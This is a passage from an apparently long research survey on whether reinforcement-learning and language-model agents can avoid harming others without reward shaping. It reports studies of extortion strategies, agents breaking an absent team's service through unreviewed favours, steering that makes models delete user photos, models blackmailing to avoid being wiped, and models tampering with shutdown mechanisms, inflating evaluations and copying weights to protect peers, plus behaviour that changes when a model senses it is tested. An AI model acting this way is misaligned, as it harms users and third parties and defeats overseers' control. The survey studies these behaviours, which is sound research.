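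These learners had direct access to each other's parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share in Coin Game fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that its co-player is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false whenever the co-player is shaping too.

Shaping works on selfish partners as well. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one, using a perspective swap to estimate how well the co-player is doing. It cooperates until its co-player's moves have harmed it too much, punishes for a set number of steps, and then cooperates again. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector received 4 instead of 5. The cooperative policy alone earned 0.7 per round against a co-player trained with PPO, which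 earned 3.7. With switching, the pair's total reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The PPO learner's reward function never changed, but it learned to avoid harming its partner because exploitation no longer increased its own reward.

Punishment is also a harm, though. In a small version of Cleanup where agents can knock each other out for five rounds, the switching agent tried to do this about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 attempts when cooperative agents played each other. The group did no better than when the agent simply cooperated.

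### Learning to read a co-player within one game

How much an agent gains from shaping its partner's behaviour depends on the partner. The biologically minded literature on repeated games calls one extreme case extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps most of the benefit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. A partner that always defects against it ends up with 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extorter gets 3.73, so a partner that learns from its own reward moves towards cooperation.

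If two extorters meet and neither changes, they end up defecting permanently, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected. But each would earn more by cooperating more, so if both keep learning, each leads the other to cooperate more. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, traced the success of shaping to this mechanism. Shaping seemed to require two kinds of agent: ordinary learners that update often, and shapers that observe those updates over many games.

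*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one kind is enough. Its agents were sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game and can therefore adapt during it without changing their weights. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it received 2 and the other received −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it faced.

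Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard actor-critic method. For the others, they trained a model to predict the moves and rewards in a game, used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifted the agent towards moves that turned out well in the simulation. Across ten random seeds, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with each other, even though each maximised only its own reward.

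The agents ended in mutual defection after either of two changes to the training. In the first, they played only other learning agents. In the second, they met the original mixture of co-players but were told at the start of each game whom they faced, including the five probabilities if it was a program. An agent told this has no need to work out its co-player's strategy from its moves, so it never develops the adaptability that makes it open to extortion.

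Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify each co-player's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With the actor-critic method it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation would have given it.
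3. They trained two extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game as they adapted and between games as their weights changed.

The last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method because some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the seed. The evidence also comes from only one game with two moves. It shows that ordinary training on an agent's own reward can produce cooperation if the co-players vary enough, but the designer still has to choose how they vary.

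### When nobody sees the help

An agent can only reciprocate help that it notices. Malenfant and Richards (2026) tested this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a small grid where two agents share one key. Each agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 if both doors open. To get this bonus, the agent that uses the key first has to put it down for the other. Agents see only the squares around them, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other left it there.

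An agent loses nothing by leaving the key for the other, and both benefit, so even a selfish agent has no reason to keep it. Yet all nine learning algorithms opened both doors less often than agents moving at random. Showing the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When each agent could also see its own last action, plain policy-gradient learners sometimes succeeded, but the more elaborate methods tested still failed. Adding a correction term that accounts for the agent's own learning made success more consistent. Two versions of LOLA reached similar success rates but were less stable.

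Hidden harm poses the same problem. An agent that never finds the key cannot tell whether its co-player kept it or the key was out of sight, so it does not know whether to retaliate.

### Leaving, gossip and selection between groups

Co-players can also leave. If a learner that defects loses its only partner and gets no reward afterwards, its return is 5 for defecting and 3/(1 − γ) for cooperating, so cooperation gives the higher return when γ > 0.4. But losing a partner does not deter defection if the learner can immediately find another trusting one. Partner choice therefore works best when agents know something about one another's past.

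Cooperation can depend on what agents know about each other. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents saw potential partners' recent moves and chose whom to play. When these histories were anonymous, defectors could not tell cooperators from retaliators, and mutual cooperation spread. Adding identities hindered it. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents judged a co-player by direct experience and by its reputation, which spread through gossip. In a group of ten, cooperation declined when the researchers removed either source of information.

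Selection can also act on groups. Suppose an evolutionary process copies the most successful players of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If it copies individuals, lone defectors spread, because they get 5. If it copies pairs according to their total, cooperating pairs spread, because they get 6, while mixed pairs get 5 and defecting pairs get 2. Morri and colleagues cite 2019 work by Wang and colleagues, who used evolution to learn intrinsic rewards that encourage altruism. Agents trained on such rewards no longer maximise only their task's reward, and group selection does not protect anyone outside the group it favours.

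### Applying the three-part test

| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its own return after the co-player's next update | Its later reward, through the co-player's response | The co-player, by what it punishes |
| Training against varied co-players (Weis and colleagues) | Its own return | Its later reward, through the co-player's response | The co-players, by what they punish |
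| Switching between cooperation and punishment (Morri and colleagues) | Its own return plus or minus an estimate of the co-player's | The swapped value estimate and the co-player's moves | The author of the learner's own reward |
| Evolved intrinsic rewards | Its task reward plus an evolved one | The process of selection | Whoever chose what selection favours |

LOLA and training against varied co-players meet even the strict reading of "without reward shaping", and neither infers anyone's reward. Both are consistent with Balogh's theorem, because the co-players' responses make the agent's reward depend on what happens to the co-players.

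The drawback is that the agent learns to avoid retaliation, which is not the same as avoiding harm. If a co-player punishes a harmless refusal, the agent learns to give in, as victims of extortion do. If two agents spare each other at a third party's expense, their rewards do not discourage it. Martucci and colleagues cite simulations in which independent Q-learners that set prices learned to keep them high. The sellers avoided a price war at their customers' expense, though researchers still debate how far this result extends to real markets.

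### A co-player that cannot answer

Suppose now that the partner notices a defection only with probability q, and then defects for ever. The calculation for grim trigger gives a new condition for cooperation:

γ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

| Chance that the partner notices and retaliates | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 0% | None is high enough |

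A person who will never learn who robbed them is in the last row, and an infant, an animal or a simple program may be too. Defecting against a partner that always cooperates earns 5 in every round instead of 3, so a more patient learner gains more in total from defecting. A partner that forgets, or that the learner will never meet again, deters it no more than one that cannot see what it did.

Deterrence depends on the victim's power to retaliate as much as on perception. A harm that disables the victim removes that power, so reciprocity may deter a small theft but fail to deter a killing. The incentive to spare a co-player shrinks as the co-player becomes more vulnerable, and it disappears when the co-player most needs protection.

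In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an update rule, the procedure by which an agent changes its policy after each match, to earn as much as possible over the agent's lifetime. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a copy of itself, the agent reached mutual cooperation in 93.4% of rounds. Against an ordinary learner, it ended up cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. At those rates, the agent gets about 4.4 per round and the learner about 0.6, less than the learner could have secured by always defecting.

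The ordinary learner could retaliate, but its learning rule left it open to manipulation. When the shaper played its final policy from the first match on, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the gradual change in the shaper's behaviour must have led it to cooperate. Even the cooperation between copies is not purely self-interested, because Lee and colleagues trained each copy on the pair's average return.

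One reply is that third parties can retaliate on a victim's behalf. People punish cruelty to infants and animals, and gossip can make a thief unwelcome among strangers. This raises the effective value of q and protects many who could not protect themselves. But punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, so if the third parties are also own-reward learners, each does better by leaving the punishment to others, unless it too would suffer for standing by. Third-party punishment therefore usually depends on someone in the group caring about what happened to the victim.

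### Forbearance and concern

An agent shows forbearance when it refrains from harm because causing harm would reduce its own reward. It shows concern when it considers the co-player's condition whether or not the co-player can respond. Forbearance and concern can produce the same behavior between equals who meet often, but the behavior differs when retaliation becomes impossible. Psychologists similarly separate distress from concern by letting people leave.

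The agents that Weis and colleagues trained avoid harm out of self-interest. Partway through training, they often defected against programs that did not behave like tit-for-tat, which is the best reply to such programs. Their cooperation may also depend on not noticing that the game always lasts 100 rounds. Defecting in the last round carries no penalty, so a player that knows the length has no reason to cooperate in that round, or in round 99, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs, but a more capable agent might learn to count the rounds.

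Forbearance is harder for a partner to exploit than unconditional concern, and further training on the agent's own reward reinforces it for as long as retaliation remains likely. That makes it a reasonable basis for dealings between trading programs or self-driving cars, which can record what others did and refuse to deal with them again. But it gives a household robot no reason to be careful around a baby when nobody is watching.

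## Language-model agents

Unlike a household robot that starts from random parameters, an agent built on a large language model starts with a great deal of information about babies. The model first trains to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of which describes injuries, thefts, apologies and laws. The agent's starting parameters therefore reflect what harms people, so Balogh's theorem does not settle whether such an agent is indifferent.

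Learning from text what hurts people doesn't necessarily make a language model avoid hurting them. The same text also depicts poisoners, blackmailers and con artists, and a model that predicts it well can continue a villain's lines as well as a victim's. Only experiments can show whether knowledge of harm makes a language-model agent less likely to cause it.

### Knowing about harm and acting on it

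*Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* tests whether models that book trips take animals into account without being told to. Under a neutral prompt, nine of the ten models scored below chance. The test has only 13 scenarios, and its makers classified the options themselves. A low score need not mean that a model prefers cruelty, since a bullfight may match a user's request better than the other outings. Still, the models surely knew that bullfights hurt bulls, and this seems to have had little effect on their bookings.

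Models trained on similar text can also behave very differently. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated world with scarce resources, where they could share with other agents or attack them. Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. These figures come from one default prompt, so the simulation illustrates the variation between models but is weak evidence of how any of them would treat people.

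### Favours that hurt an absent team

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measures harm to a third party that cannot respond. Two copies of a model work on separate coding tasks in a shared repository, and each can edit only the files it owns. An agent that needs a change to the other's file has to ask a reviewer, who approves only harmless changes. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer goes offline, but the file's owner can still make the change as a favour, without review. On "trap" tasks, the obvious way to make the change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team. A safe way always exists and serves the requester equally well, so any harm is an unnecessary side effect.

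The agents had no shared reward and no instruction to help each other, but owners still did favours on 29% to 70% of tasks, depending on the model and the warm-up. On trap tasks, 43.7% of favours broke the absent team's service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused this harm in at most 1.4% of its favours, because it often found the safe alternative. The rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75%.

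Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies on GPT-6 Luna. They tested the first four conditions in the table on a mixture of tasks and the last four on trap tasks alone.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, no remedy | 86% | 44.7% |
| Agents told to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 33.3% |
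| Agents told to edit only what their own task needs | 0% | No favours |
| Trap tasks, no remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Feedback listing the edited files after a failure | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Feedback identifying the change that caused the failure | 87% | 20.7% |

The rule about requests stopped agents from asking owners directly. But owners still saw the requests to the reviewer in the shared channel and acted on them unasked, and their favours were as harmful as before. Removing the channel ended this. Assuming favours were as common on trap tasks as on the others, removing the channel cut harmful favours from about 38 per 100 trap tasks to about 7. The penalty cut them from 34 to 17, and the two kinds of feedback to 21 and 18. Changing who saw a request prevented more harm than a penalty or feedback did, but it also stopped most of the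 help, and the share of tasks that requesters finished fell from 86% to 20%. When agents could edit only what their own task needed, requesters finished none.

The feedback results are the most direct evidence of dispositions the models already had. The agents learned from feedback that something had broken, but they received no penalty. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to use such information, yet feedback roughly halved the harmful share of favours, so something in the model gave weight to the absent team's loss. This may not have been concern, because a model trained on programming has had a lot of practice at fixing the faults behind failing tests, whoever owns the service.

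The tendency to help was also easy to eliminate. When Choudhury and colleagues cut the owner's turns per task from 15 to 8, the share of tasks with favours fell from 86% to 43%, and with 4 turns it fell to zero. Instructing the agents to help where possible raised it to 87%, even with 4 turns.

### How models treat one another

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for concern more directly. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They studied how AI models treat other AI models, and nobody knows whether such models have welfare. The results are therefore not direct evidence about harm to people, but they show what a language model's apparent concern responds to.

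One study placed Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in seven settings. In one, the model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and another agent cannot start work unless the model gives up some of its places. In another, the model manages a subagent that receives abusive comments on its code. In a third, a user asks the model to build an experiment that might distress the model being studied, for example by giving it impossible tasks.

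Averaged over all settings, Claude showed regard in 38% of cases and the other models in 27% to 32%. The models offered kind words more often than they acted on the subagent's behalf. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted the insulted subagent in 43% of their combined trials, but no model reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10%.

Some of Claude's behaviour varied with the circumstances as real concern would. When a peer asked for help with a proof, Claude stayed with its own task if the peer showed little distress and nearly always helped if the distress was severe. When Claude monitored conversations, it always stepped in to stop hostility if stepping in left fewer than three other conversations unchecked, and it stepped in less often as that number rose.

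Other results are harder to explain as concern for others. In a setting where agents compete for resources, Cassel and colleagues varied both the peer's real identity and the identity Claude was told. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51% of trials, but to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. The label had a clear effect, while the effect of the peer's real identity was not statistically significant. Claude usually explained its choices without mentioning the label. It justified giving to a peer with its own name as efficient, and refusing others as staying focused on its task.

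Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, although one of those gaps did not replicate. Gemini's bias came mainly from two settings, and Grok treated other Grok models worse than the rest. Cassel and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that a model may identify with its own family or trust models that reason as it does. Whatever the cause, a shared name does not show what another agent needs. An agent that gives more to others with its own name may give least to those who differ most from it, and the same can happen when an agent judges others by its own reward.

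Concern for another agent can also harm people. Cassel and colleagues cite Potter and colleagues (2026), who found that all eight leading models they tested acted to protect another model from being shut down. The models inflated its evaluations, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere, against the intentions of the people in charge.

### Steering a model towards harm and away from it

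Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In activation steering, they find a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to some concept, and add a vector in that direction at one layer as the model produces text.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction in language models' activations that represents pain. They averaged a model's activations over sentences about physical, emotional, social, moral and mental pain, and subtracted the average over control sentences, such as ones about fear or anger. They then removed the main patterns of variation among the control sentences. This direction separated pain sentences from control sentences in all 25 models they tested. It did so about as well in the 11 models trained only to predict text, so the representation seems to come from the training text.

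They then gave three Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons, after training the models to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the more harmful option. The random direction is a control that disturbs the network by the same amount.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
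| Delete the user's photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights instead of turning on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Carry out a harmful request instead of declining | 9% | 41% | 58% | 60% |

The paper's version of 31 October 2026 contradicts McRae's press article *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (2026), which presented the research as showing that models harm people to get relief. The photo button in the table offered no relief. When Tagliabue and colleagues added a promise that it would relieve the model's pain, the model chose it less often, in 55% of trials. When relief did no harm and the other button did nothing, steered models pressed the relief button in 56% of trials,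 compared with 86% for unsteered models.

The steering also does not seem to create a preference for harm. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. It named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, and it never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse. The steering apparently makes the harmful option stand out, whatever the question. Calling the steering direction "pain" may also be an overstatement. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that steering with a pain direction made a model's text self-critical, with words like "guilty" and "worthless", but produced no words for physical pain in any of 160 completions.

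The experiment shows how easily steering can disable a model's avoidance of harm. Steering left the model's accuracy on factual questions at 69% but completely changed its choices. Even steering in a random direction raised the share of harmful requests that it carried out from 9% to 41%. These results come from one model family and a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. In 560 trials without steering, the models never chose the photo button after a user had merely insulted or manipulated them.

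The pain direction was more active than in neutral conversations when a user mistreated the model, and less active than in neutral conversations when a user described their own suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion were more active for the user's suffering than for the model's mistreatment. This matters for the idea of making a network represent itself and others alike, because a designer who wanted a model's aversion to its own pain to extend to other people's pain would start with the two far apart on the pain direction. The comparison is imperfect because the mistreatment involved hostility, while the users' suffering was mostly grief, illness or crisis.

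Steering can also reduce harm. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used a direction that represents a model's usual helpful-assistant character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests across nine languages. Steering towards the assistant character cut this to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised it to 57.7%. This method requires no penalty or list of harms, but it works only while the steering is on.

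### Teaching the reasons

Training data can change a model more permanently. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model that manages a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

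Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved on average across the three tests.

| Added training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
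| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that behaviour made them far more effective. The conversations about other people's dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with a small fraction of the text, even though the AI in them only gave advice. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

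The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment, where training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction linked to awareness of being tested, which is another reason to distrust its score on the tests.

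Kutasov and colleagues also worked on the starting point. They suspect that Claude 4 treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. They therefore took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which Anthropic describes as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. They then trained it on a little ordinary conversation data. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. In these experiments, a model could have learned well what blackmail does to its victim and still commit it most of the time.

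The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show whether the disposition would survive rewards that favour harm. The earlier argument about unlearning requires that it would. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

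The disposition also depended on the model's sense of its identity. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models described Claude's values and their own somewhat differently. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, warned more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which worked best, so their results show that wide generalisation is possible, not that it is usual.

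### A learned reward underneath

Companies usually train a language model on human preferences before they release it. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. This is reinforcement learning with a learned reward, and it is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning because it infers what people value from their choices. Kutasov and colleagues say that the great majority of Claude 4's training in good behaviour used this method.

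| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | No reward, only accuracy in predicting the next word | The text | The people who wrote it |
| Training on human preferences | A learned reward | The comparisons between answers | The people who compared them, and whoever instructed them |
| Training on documents and advice (Kutasov and colleagues) | No reward, only accuracy in predicting the examples | The examples | Anthropic, through its constitution |
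| Steering | Nothing, because no training takes place | The choice of direction | Whoever chose the examples that define it |
| Harm feedback (Choudhury and colleagues) | Nothing, because no training takes place | The messages the agent reads | Whoever wrote the absent team's tests |

A released model's restraint is poor evidence that an agent can avoid harm without the three excluded methods. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a safe way to do a favour, or Claude Opus 4.8 comforted a subagent, the model could have learned this behaviour from text, from human preferences or in later training. The testers could not tell which, because they received only the finished models.

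The documents and stories are closer to a clean test because they worked on a model that had never been trained for reward. But other language models wrote many of the examples, and models trained on human preferences can pass those preferences on through their writing. The conversation data came from Anthropic's ordinary training mix, which may also reflect human preferences.

A cleaner experiment would start with a model trained only on text written by people, then train it on a game where harming others sometimes increases the reward, using only the task reward and without restricting its actions. This would meet the strict reading of "without reward shaping", because any concern the agent had for others would come from its starting parameters. A second agent with the same network but random starting parameters would show how much harm the game produces without pretraining. If the first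 agent did less harm, researchers could continue the training to see how long the difference lasted, both where harm increases the reward and where it does not.
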